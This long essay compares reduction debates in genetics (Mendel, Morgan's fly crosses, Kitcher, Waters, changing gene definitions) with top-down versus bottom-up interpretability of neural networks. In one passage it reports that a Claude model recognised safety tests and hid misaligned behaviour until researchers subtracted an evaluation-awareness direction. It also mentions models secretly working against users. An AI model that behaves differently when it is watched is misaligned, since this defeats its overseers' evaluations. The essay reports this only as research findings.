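# Reductionism in molecular biology and complex-systems physics as precedents for interpreting neural networks

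## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, rather than on instructions that a person wrote, so its makers can run it without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Researchers disagree about how to do this. Bottom-up work starts from components and their connections and builds up to behaviour, while top-down work starts from behaviour, or from patterns across the whole network, and goes into detail only where needed. Both camps appeal to the history of biology and physics, where scientists have long argued over reduction, which means explaining or deriving what is known at a higher level from what is known about the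 parts.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for a top-down approach to interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A complex system has a huge number of components with countless weak, nonlinear connections between them, and it has emergent properties that a few of the same components would lack. Scientists who study such systems start with higher-level properties. Meteorologists do not trace air molecules, biologists do not work up from subatomic particles, and few psychologists try to weigh each neuron's contribution to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider today's AI models complex systems too, so they think interpretability researchers should start the same way. They also point out that models often keep most of their overall behaviour after someone removes entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation between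 components matters far more than any component alone. They favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons.

The usefulness of a bottom-up explanation depends largely on the level at which it starts. Weather forecasters ignore molecules but still work from the bottom up, starting at an intermediate level with equations for pressure, temperature and wind in small cells of air. Biologists similarly ignore quarks but analyzed the gene molecule by molecule. These examples show that some levels are too low to be useful, which hardly anyone in interpretability would deny. They don't show whether the components that interpretability researchers have chosen are at one of those levels.

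The argument from compression is harder to answer. An explanation helps only if a person can understand it, and the numbers that make up an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense them into a paragraph. If someone could, that would suggest a far smaller model could have done the same job. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Keeping only a model's core features would compress it but lose the long tail of edge cases, where risks often arise.

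This is a strong argument against an explanation that is both short and complete. It is weaker against a long explanation divided among many specialists, as biologists' knowledge of the cell is, and it counts equally against a short top-down explanation, which also drops edge cases. There is also reason to expect that some compression is possible. A network that does well on inputs it never saw in training has learned regularities, and regularities make data compressible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). This doesn't show that people could understand the compressed version. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the claim that they could the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and offer it as a conjecture on which the whole field depends. Hendrycks and Hiscott call much the same claim an assumption, so the two papers differ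 less over what researchers know than over which research is worth pursuing.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, drew the opposite lesson from biology. They wrote that cells, genes and brains must have looked irreducible to the first people who studied them, yet those people founded sciences instead of declaring the subject uninterpretable. They expected networks to be interpretable too, because constraints produce order. Natural selection does not favour organisms for being easy to understand, but organisms must economise on energy and space and must encode their genetic material in DNA and RNA, and such limits produce recurring designs that biologists can recognise. Networks also work under limits, such as the number of parameters and the operations that the architecture allows. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that people can fully interpret networks,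 with an effort comparable to what biology has taken. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argued that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and that AI researchers "should be as ambitious as biologists".

### Inside a neural network

A network takes in a list of numbers, for instance an encoding of some text, and passes it through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the sum. The output of neuron $i$, called its activation, is $a_i = \sigma(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i)$, where the $x_j$ are its inputs, the $w_{ij}$ its weights and $b_i$ the constant. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations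 change with every input. Gurnee and colleagues studied language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights and constants together); the smallest had about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000.

A *feature* is a property of the input or computation that researchers take a network to represent, usually as a direction in its activation space. One example is "this text is in French." The term has no settled definition.

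A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that, according to the researchers who identified it, carries out one task. A well-known example, described in 2022, is the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. If $n$ features share $d$ dimensions and $n > d$, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

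A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to undo this overlap. It approximates a list of activations $x$ as a sum, $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where the $d_i$ come from a large learned dictionary and only a few of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are nonzero. Each item in the dictionary is called a *latent* and is a candidate feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and combine by addition. A second SAE trained from scratch on the same network may learn different latents.

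*Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes, much as a geneticist knocks out a gene. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that were active almost only on French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French by 8 per cent on average and left its error on other text nearly unchanged. In the largest model, the error on French rose by 0.2 per cent.

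*Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers can find such a direction easily, for example by taking the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts.

### Three kinds of reduction

"Reductionism" covers at least three claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) stresses that none straightforwardly entails another. *Ontological* reduction is the claim that each organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, so there can be no biological difference without a physical one. Nearly all biologists and philosophers now accept it. *Methodological* reduction is the advice to investigate living systems at the lowest possible level. It is contested because a researcher who looks only there may miss what matters at higher levels. *Epistemic* reduction is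 the claim that knowledge about a higher level reduces to knowledge about a lower one. In the strict version, the higher-level theory follows logically from the lower-level one, while in a looser version, facts about the parts explain particular higher-level facts.

Ontological reduction is not at issue for neural networks, because a network is a mathematical function whose weights and architecture fix its output for any input. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject methodological reduction, since they argue about where research should start and where money should go. Their advice reflects a doubt about the looser version of epistemic reduction, because the argument from compression concerns what anyone could ever explain from the parts. The strict version hardly arises yet, because nobody has a general theory of network behaviour to try to deduce.

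The methodological claim is distinct from the epistemic one, since a researcher can believe that an explanation from the parts exists and still think that searching for it is a poor use of the next ten years. Even a successful search might disappoint. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that low-level explanations may be difficult or impossible to turn into higher-level ones, so a full account of the circuits might still leave questions about a model's overall conduct unanswered. The camps are also less sharply opposed than their slogans suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few positions in biology take the extreme view that molecular biology makes every other field dispensable or the opposite view that it contributes nothing to them.

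### When a precedent carries over

A case from the history of science bears on neural networks only if whatever produced its outcome has a counterpart in them. Biologists eventually understood a great deal about genes, but applying that precedent to networks requires knowing what about genes made this possible and whether networks share it. Gurnee and colleagues also name fields that flourished, and we cannot tell from a list of successes how often such efforts fail. Even their list is mixed, since it includes the brain, and Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the incompleteness of neuroscience in support of their own side.

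Neural networks are also easier to measure and manipulate than biological specimens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know every weight in a network exactly, can repeat an experiment and get the identical result, and can alter any part at any moment to arbitrary precision. Gurnee and colleagues add that the experiments are quick and need few resources. Biologists work with noisy instruments on specimens that differ from one another. If a bottom-up programme in biology failed because its measurements were poor, its failure is therefore weak evidence about networks. Failure despite good measurements is stronger evidence, because better access would not have helped.

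Potts takes this access as grounds for optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the same facts as an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism", since researchers understand each part of a network but still do not understand the network. Their reading seems closer to the current situation, because researchers lack the right variables. Features cannot be read directly off the weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could look for them. Biologists also had to work out what their units were, so the history of biology may be a better guide here than the difference in instruments suggests.

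Some of Potts's adjectives need qualifying. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but not the algorithm a network learns, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that networks are grown rather than built. A network is also closed and deterministic only when studied alone. In use, it is part of a larger system that may pick words at random, call other programs and run for many steps. An explanation of the network may not explain what that system does.

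### Where practitioners stand

Much of the dispute is now about interpretability's track record. Hendrycks and Hiscott review a decade of techniques that excited people and then disappointed them. In 2021, researchers reported that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried another dataset. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. When researchers used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, they performed worse than a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent", which is hard to reconcile with the results that other critics of the field accept.

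Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is one of those critics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, the team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work on whatever would most help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for that aim. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had supervised *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and co-written the part of it that refers to cells and genes. He had already moved away from full reverse-engineering by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and he explained the change in a public talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

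The team's reasons are partly disappointment, with its own work as well as other people's. It lists obstacles that show no sign of yielding:

- Superposition, especially where features spread across several layers.
- Errors in SAEs and similar methods, whose reconstructions still miss a significant part of the activations.
- Self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one, so that the experiment gives no clean answer.
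- The growing use of models over many steps and with external tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated.

The other reason is that models now do things that safety researchers care about, and researchers have been able to act on partial understanding. The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become good at recognising tests. Its researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, which the field had spent years on, did no better.

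Google DeepMind's evidence supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice on method more than their doubts about what is possible. Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out success for the ambitious programme, which it calls one bet among several. It wants work that produces useful results within about ten years, but a biologist with no such deadline could accept all of its evidence and continue with reductionist research. It also says SAEs have found things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about.

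Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was speaking for himself, answered within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms can help distinguish between hypotheses that its outward behaviour cannot, such as whether it is secretly working against its users, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He also disputed the claim that progress was lacking. The GPT-2 circuit of 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and left out much of the rest of the network. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is a small fraction of a head). He admits that the comparison is not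 quite fair, because they train new models to be interpretable rather than taking existing ones apart, and that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

A commenter on Gao's post made a stronger version of the argument from compression. Even someone with plenty of time and only one question to answer about a model would need all the detail to be certain of the answer, because they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. This seems right about certainty, but it doesn't rule out explanations that are good without being certain. The commenter asked why anyone would call the pursuit of those ambitious.

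Anthropic's researchers have focused more closely on a network's individual parts, and their work has come to be described in biological terms. Google DeepMind, for example, refers in passing to "Anthropic's model biology work". Gao describes their circuit tracing as giving up some rigour in order to handle the largest models.

The argument continued into 2026. A forum post in circulation by June, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that proxy tasks make interpretability compete with methods that skip the work of looking inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. A retrospective on a workshop called "Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability" appeared the same month and shows that some researchers who still want full understanding have turned to physics for help.

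## Was Mendelian genetics reduced to molecular biology?

Classical genetics grew out of Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Geneticists bred organisms, counted the offspring and worked out how traits pass from one generation to the next. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, molecular biologists found out what genes consist of and how they act. Philosophers then argued for decades over whether molecular biology had reduced classical genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many of them came to doubt that it had, and that the debate has since become less intense. Much of the argument was about how to connect the terms of a high-level description to the parts underneath, a problem that interpretability researchers now face too.

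### Genetics without molecules

Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students developed classical genetics mostly by studying fruit flies. They used "gene" to mean a factor that sits at a particular place on a chromosome (a threadlike body in the cell nucleus) and comes in alternative versions, or alleles. A fly has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and passes on one of each pair in every egg or sperm.

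A standard example is a cross credited to Calvin Bridges, one of Morgan's students. One mutant allele gives a fly purple eyes instead of red, and a mutant allele of a different gene gives it shrunken, "vestigial" wings. Both are recessive, so each shows only in a fly with two copies. Bridges took females that had inherited both normal alleles from one parent and both mutant alleles from the other, and mated them with purple-eyed, vestigial-winged males. In this kind of cross, called a testcross, the father contributes only recessive alleles, so each offspring's appearance shows which alleles were in its mother's egg.

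| Eyes | Wings | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Normal | 1,339 |
| Purple | Vestigial | 1,195 |
| Red | Vestigial | 151 |
| Purple | Normal | 154 |

If the two genes were inherited independently, each kind would make up about a quarter of the 2,839 flies, or 710. Instead, most offspring had one of the two combinations that their mother had received from her parents. The other 305, called recombinants, came from eggs formed after the mother's paired chromosomes had exchanged material somewhere between the two genes. The recombination frequency is 305/2,839, or 10.7 per cent. Alfred Sturtevant, another of Morgan's students, realised that such percentages could serve as distances, since an exchange is more likely to happen between genes that lie far apart. Geneticists used them to map the order of genes along chromosomes without needing to know anything about DNA.

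### Deriving one theory from another

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He treated a theory as a set of statements. To reduce a theory $T_2$ to a theory $T_1$ is to deduce the statements of $T_2$ from those of $T_1$. If $T_2$ contains terms that $T_1$ lacks, the deduction also needs bridge principles $B$, which link the terms of one theory to those of the other:

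$$T_1 + B \vdash T_2$$

Here $\vdash$ means "logically implies". The usual example is the deduction of the gas laws from the kinetic theory. The gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature, but the kinetic theory describes moving molecules, and no single molecule has a temperature. A bridge principle is therefore needed to relate the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and the gas laws then follow. Nagel valued such deductions because he thought they explained the laws deduced.

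Kitcher (1984) pointed out in *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences* that even reductions in physics are less tidy than Nagel's model suggests. Physicists derive the gas laws only by making idealised assumptions about molecules, and Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's mechanics only by neglecting small terms. Kenneth Schaffner, who from the late 1960s did most to apply Nagel's model to genetics, loosened it to allow for such cases, so that scientists could deduce a corrected version of the old theory that closely resembles the original. He expected biologists to link "gene" to sequences of DNA, and "dominant" to what those sequences cause a cell to make, and then to derive a corrected Mendelian genetics from chemistry. He also argued in 1974 that this kind of reduction was peripheral to molecular biologists' daily work.

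David Hull objected in the early 1970s that the links between Mendelian and molecular terms would be hopelessly complex. One allele may be dominant over another for any of several molecular reasons, and the same kind of molecular mechanism may produce dominance in one case and not in another. The first problem is an instance of multiple realisation, in which one higher-level kind is made up in many ways at the lower level.

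### Kitcher's objections

Kitcher argued that a Nagel-style reduction of genetics would require general laws to derive, bridge principles to derive them with, and a derivation that improves the explanation. He thought genetics met none of these requirements.

The obvious candidate for a law of classical genetics is Mendel's second law, which states that different genes pass on independently, but Bridges's flies violate it. One could restrict the law to genes on different chromosome pairs. Kitcher replied that the amended law is of little use, because a geneticist who knows how chromosomes behave can work out the expected ratios directly, for organisms with one, two or several sets of chromosomes. The amended law also doesn't cover genes on the same chromosome, and mapping those genes was a major part of the subject. On Kitcher's account, classical genetics is mainly a way of reasoning. A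 geneticist proposes how many genes affect a trait, what each combination of alleles does and where the genes lie, then calculates what the offspring should look like and compares the result with the counts.

This seems right as a description of the subject, but it counts more against Nagel's format than against reduction, because a way of reasoning has premises and a reductionist could be satisfied with deriving those premises.

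The objection about bridge principles asks for a statement of the form "$x$ is a gene if and only if $M(x)$", where $M$ uses only molecular terms. Kitcher went through the candidates. Genes have no fixed length. They are not simply the stretches between a "start" and a "stop" signal in the DNA, since a mutation can put extra signals inside a gene. Some stretches that geneticists counted as genes never serve as templates for a protein at all, such as the regulatory site in the lac operon, a genetic switch in bacteria. History may matter as well. If a freak of nature assembled the exact molecule of a fruit fly gene somewhere in outer space, Kitcher was unsure that it would be a gene. (Biologists have since revised their definition more than once.)

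Listing the molecular structure of every gene that has ever existed, and defining a gene as anything with one of those structures, would not reduce the laws of genetics to molecular biology. Kitcher conceded that such a list is possible in principle, because the number of actual genes is finite. But a law of genetics must also hold for the indefinitely many genes that could have arisen but did not, and the listed structures have nothing in common that would let anyone extend the list to them.

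Reductionists could get around this by finding a molecular property that all genes share with many things that are not genes, and deriving the law for everything with that property. Kitcher considered this and thought it hopeless, since it would require a general law about how all DNA passes to offspring. But it doesn't look hopeless for the amended second law. A chromosome carries all its DNA with it, so any two stretches of DNA on different chromosome pairs are normally inherited independently, whether or not they are genes. Geneticists now routinely map stretches that are not genes by counting recombinants, much as Bridges did. The derivation needs only the premise that genes are pieces of chromosomes. Kitcher himself reasoned this way elsewhere in the paper. Molecular biologists showed that genes can copy themselves by showing that any DNA can, and he remarked that this bypasses the question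 of which segments are genes.

If that is correct, Kitcher's case depends mainly on his argument about explanation. Genes on different chromosome pairs are inherited independently because of how the chromosomes separate. Before an egg or sperm forms, the chromosomes line up in matching pairs, and the members of each pair then separate. Which member of one pair goes to a given egg doesn't depend on which member of another pair goes there. Kitcher called any process in which paired things separate, one to each destination, a PS-process. All such processes would distribute their parts in a similar way, whatever the things were made of and whatever forces joined and separated them. He argued that a full molecular account of the same events would obscure this fact with "gory details". Even a being that could follow every molecule would miss the explanation if it didn't notice that the process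 was one of pairing and separation, and he thought that molecular terms could not pick out that kind of process.

### What molecular biology added

Kitcher did not think that molecular biology had left genetics as it was. He described three contributions, none of which is a reduction in Nagel's sense:

- *Replication.* Classical geneticists assumed that genes could copy themselves, although chemists knew of no complicated molecule that could. Mutant genes made the puzzle worse, because X-rays produced many of them and they looked like damaged molecules, yet they copied perfectly well. Watson and Crick's model solved it. Each strand of DNA serves as a template for the other, and inserting, deleting or replacing a few units leaves this ability intact.
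- *Mutation.* Geneticists had defined a mutant allele by its visible, heritable effect. Bridges then found that one such effect, at a place on the chromosome called Bar, came from an uneven exchange between chromosomes and not from a change inside a gene. Molecular biologists could define a mutation by the change in the DNA itself, which also covers mutations with no visible effect.
- *Gene action.* The allele behind sickle-cell anaemia differs from the normal one by a single unit of DNA. This changes one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The altered molecules join into long fibres once they have given up their oxygen, the red blood cells stiffen, and they block narrow vessels.

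Kitcher considered the haemoglobin case atypical because red blood cells are little more than sacks of haemoglobin, which lets researchers ignore how the body develops. He contrasted it with a mutation that affects a growing limb. A faulty protein changes the shape of cells, so cells that normally touch no longer do. Molecules that should pass between them don't arrive, certain genes stay switched off, and the limb grows wrongly. Here a biologist explains the behaviour of genes by the position of cells, which is a higher-level fact.

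C. Kenneth Waters argued in *Why the Anti-Reductionist Consensus Won't Survive* (1990) and in later papers that critics had misread what classical geneticists claimed. Morgan's group recognised that many genes contribute to eye colour. They claimed only that a difference at the purple gene's place on the chromosome causes a difference in eye colour when the other genes and the environment stay the same. Molecular biologists can identify that difference as a difference in DNA sequence, so they can connect the two theories without a molecular definition of every gene. On this view, molecular biology explains the differences that classical geneticists had been tracking. Waters's reply also weakens Kitcher's case that haemoglobin is atypical. Kitcher complained that the example compares two outcomes and takes normal development for granted, but on Waters's account every classical explanation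 does that.

In *Darwinian Reductionism* (2006), Alexander Rosenberg argued that biology has hardly any laws to derive and that reductionists should instead aim to explain particular events and processes. He held that higher-level explanations remain incomplete until molecular biologists fill them in or correct them. For Rosenberg, the molecular account of chromosome separation therefore improves on the one in terms of pairs, even if it is harder to follow.

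Other philosophers describe the relation in terms of mechanisms. Lindley Darden argued in 2005 that classical and molecular geneticists had mostly studied different mechanisms, such as chromosome separation and protein synthesis, which operate at different times in the life of a cell and fit together in sequence. Tudor Baetu, in *The Referential Convergence of Gene Concepts Based on Classical and Molecular Analyses* (2010), argued that the units identified by classical techniques overlap with functional elements of the DNA more closely than even Waters had allowed, and that further experiments can make the match more precise. On this account, molecular biology adds the working parts inside units that breeding experiments had already located.

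Kitcher's argument about explanation still holds after these replies, but in a narrower form. To show that the pairing and separation of chromosomes have no common molecular character, he imagined cases in which gravity pulls the pairs apart, which happens in no actual cell. Plants, fungi and animals use related proteins inherited from a common ancestor, so a molecular description of the actual process may be more unified than he supposed. But he was right about which details are relevant, because the inheritance ratios would stay the same if different proteins did the same pairing and separating. By Waters's own test of which differences make a difference, Kitcher has the better answer here.

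The same test favours the molecular explanation for a different question. In male house mice with one copy of the *t*-allele, the allele gets into 95 per cent of the sperm instead of half, which Kitcher mentioned as an exception to Mendel's rules. The pairing and separation of chromosomes can't explain this exception, so biologists had to find out what the allele does to sperm that lack it. The best level of explanation therefore depends on the question. The pairing explanation is also a success for working from the parts up, since it explains breeding results by the behaviour of chromosomes inside cells.

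### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers who claim that a network carries out some algorithm also need bridge principles, which they can test by experiment. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presented the theory as a foundation for interpretability, compares neural networks to the weather, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, and to an economy.

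Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the objects in the first pair match, $B_2$ records the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

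Geiger and colleagues then describe a small network for the same task, with four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. Two of its neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and two more do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Both neurons for a pair output zero when the two inputs match, and exactly one outputs a positive number when they differ. So a researcher can map $B_1$ onto the first two neurons and $B_2$ onto the other two.

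To test this map, the researcher swaps activations between inputs. Suppose the network is processing a matched pair followed by an unmatched pair, for which the right answer is no. The researcher runs it separately on an input whose second pair match, records the two neurons assigned to $B_2$, and writes those values into the original run. In the algorithm, changing $B_2$ to "match" changes the answer to yes. If the map is right, the network's answer must change as well, and here it does. In general the requirement is

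$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $i$ an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ the map that translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. This meets part of Kitcher's demand that a law should cover more than what actually happens, because the swaps create states that the network would not have reached by itself.

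In trained networks, variables rarely match individual neurons so neatly. An earlier team led by Geiger trained a network on this puzzle and could not match its neurons to $B_1$ and $B_2$ directly. They succeeded after rotating the axes of the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to directions spread over many neurons. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, adjusts the rotation automatically until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that do so is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

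### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit researchers to simple maps such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any one-to-one function, however complex, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order, that its layers preserve all information about the input, and that every output remains reachable from each layer. They consider these conditions reasonable for language models but note that some can fail.

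Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond their theorem to networks that could not do the task at all. They used the indirect-object task from work on GPT-2. In one example, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply "Juana". With flexible maps, they got near-perfect accuracy from untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. On the pairs puzzle, however, a flexible map reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, for an algorithm that merely copied the first object before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small.

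These maps have the same fault as Kitcher's endless definition of the gene. With enough freedom, anyone can build a bridge case by case, but it won't help with the next case. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The maps they trained worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

Multiple realisation means that one high-level kind can take many low-level forms. The network problem is worse in one respect, because Sutter and colleagues found a single low-level system that fits many high-level descriptions, including false ones. Kitcher's list might be unwieldy, but it would contain real genes. Geneticists had located purple and vestigial by breeding flies long before anyone could examine the DNA there, so the molecular search could have contradicted them. A researcher who trains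 a map to make an algorithm fit a network has no such independent check unless the experiment supplies one.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with Hilary Putnam and John Searle's older claim that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. In an example from Geiger and colleagues that is small enough to check by hand, a circuit for the pairs puzzle computes whether the first pair match, then computes the final answer from all four inputs. It never computes whether the second pair match, but anyone can work that out from the two values it does compute, so a one-to-one relabelling turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm. Setting one variable of the algorithm may then mean replacing two of the circuit's functions together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement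 under interventions does not show where in the lower-level system each high-level variable is represented.

Geiger and colleagues accept the circuit as an implementation of the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map does let a researcher control the circuit, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People almost always want an explanation to cover more than a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training, and a contorted map is little help with either. As some evidence that simpler maps do help, they cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task. Kitcher applied a similar standard when he preferred the explanation by pairing and separation because it extends to cases that look unrelated at the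 molecular level.

The problem remains even when researchers are restricted to linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an invented rule of English, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". A language model may have one direction in its activations that separates men from women, and an unrelated direction that makes a singular or plural verb more likely. A linear map can combine the two into one apparent variable. Swapping in activations from a sentence about a woman then makes "are" more likely, although the model does not use gender to choose the verb. The researchers found such a false variable in a model with a billion parameters, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also proved that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

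This is part of an older dispute. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work by connecting a direction that has no effect on the network's output to one that is normally dormant, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that relying on such a direction does not by itself make an explanation false. Sutter and colleagues instead located the fault in joining two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation.

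Nobody would seriously propose the rule about men and women, so the researchers also tested one that had been proposed, that a model might have a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. They could not find this variable in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passes the swapping test. Taking the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, and putting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that the model barely needs the apparent carry to add, even though the carry can control the answer. They do not treat it as proof, because language models can compensate for parts that they lose.

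## The changing definition of the gene and the unstable features of neural networks

Kitcher could not find a molecular definition that fitted everything geneticists called a gene, and geneticists themselves have redefined the gene every decade or two since 1909, usually because an experimental result didn't fit the old definition. They made enormous progress anyway. Interpretability researchers have also changed their basic unit, from the neuron to the direction and then to the latent. Latents are unstable too, since two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn largely different dictionaries. How much this matters depends partly on why an unsettled definition of the gene did so little to hold geneticists back.

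### A century of definitions

Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever in an egg or sperm determines a characteristic, without saying what it was made of. Morgan's group then mapped genes to positions on chromosomes and pictured them roughly as beads on a string. In this picture, a gene was the unit that affected a trait, the unit that mutated, and the smallest unit that two chromosomes could exchange.

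In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum reported that some mutant strains of a bread mould could no longer make a particular nutrient. Each strain was blocked at one step in a chain of chemical reactions. A specific enzyme carries out each step, so the slogan became "one gene, one enzyme". Biologists later changed it to "one gene, one polypeptide", because some proteins contain several chains of amino acids (polypeptides) that different genes specify. The revised slogan still left out genes whose final product is RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA.

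In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer showed that the gene, often pictured as a bead on a string, could be divided. He studied mutants of a bacterial virus that could not grow in one strain of bacteria. When he infected a bacterium of that strain with two different mutants at once, the viruses sometimes grew, because each supplied what the other lacked. If they did not grow, he concluded that both mutations had damaged the same unit of function, which he called a *cistron*. He then tested whether mutants damaged in the same cistron could exchange genetic material. An exchange between the two damaged sites was the only way to produce a normal virus, and only normal viruses could grow in the strain that blocked the mutants, so he could detect extremely rare exchanges. He found them at a great many sites within a cistron. The unit of function was therefore much larger than the unit of recombination (the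 *recon*) or the unit of mutation (the *muton*), both of which turned out to be as small as a single letter of DNA.

By the 1960s, biologists could describe a gene as a stretch of DNA that codes for a product. In 1977, they discovered that many genes come in pieces. A cell copies the whole stretch into RNA, cuts out long sections called introns, and joins the remaining sections, called exons. It can also join different selections of exons, so one gene may specify several proteins. Other genes overlap. Because cells read the code three letters at a time, starting one letter later can make the same DNA specify an unrelated protein. A whole gene can also sit inside another gene's intron.

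*What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein, Bruce and colleagues, 2007) reviewed this history after the ENCODE consortium had surveyed about 1 per cent of the human genome in detail. The survey made the boundaries of genes look even less definite. Only about half of the processed RNA it detected came from known genes. For more than half of 399 well-studied genes, the consortium found RNA that began upstream of the known start in at least one of 12 tissues. Some of these RNA copies began two or three genes away. If biologists counted any overlapping copies as one gene, many genes they had always treated as separate would merge.

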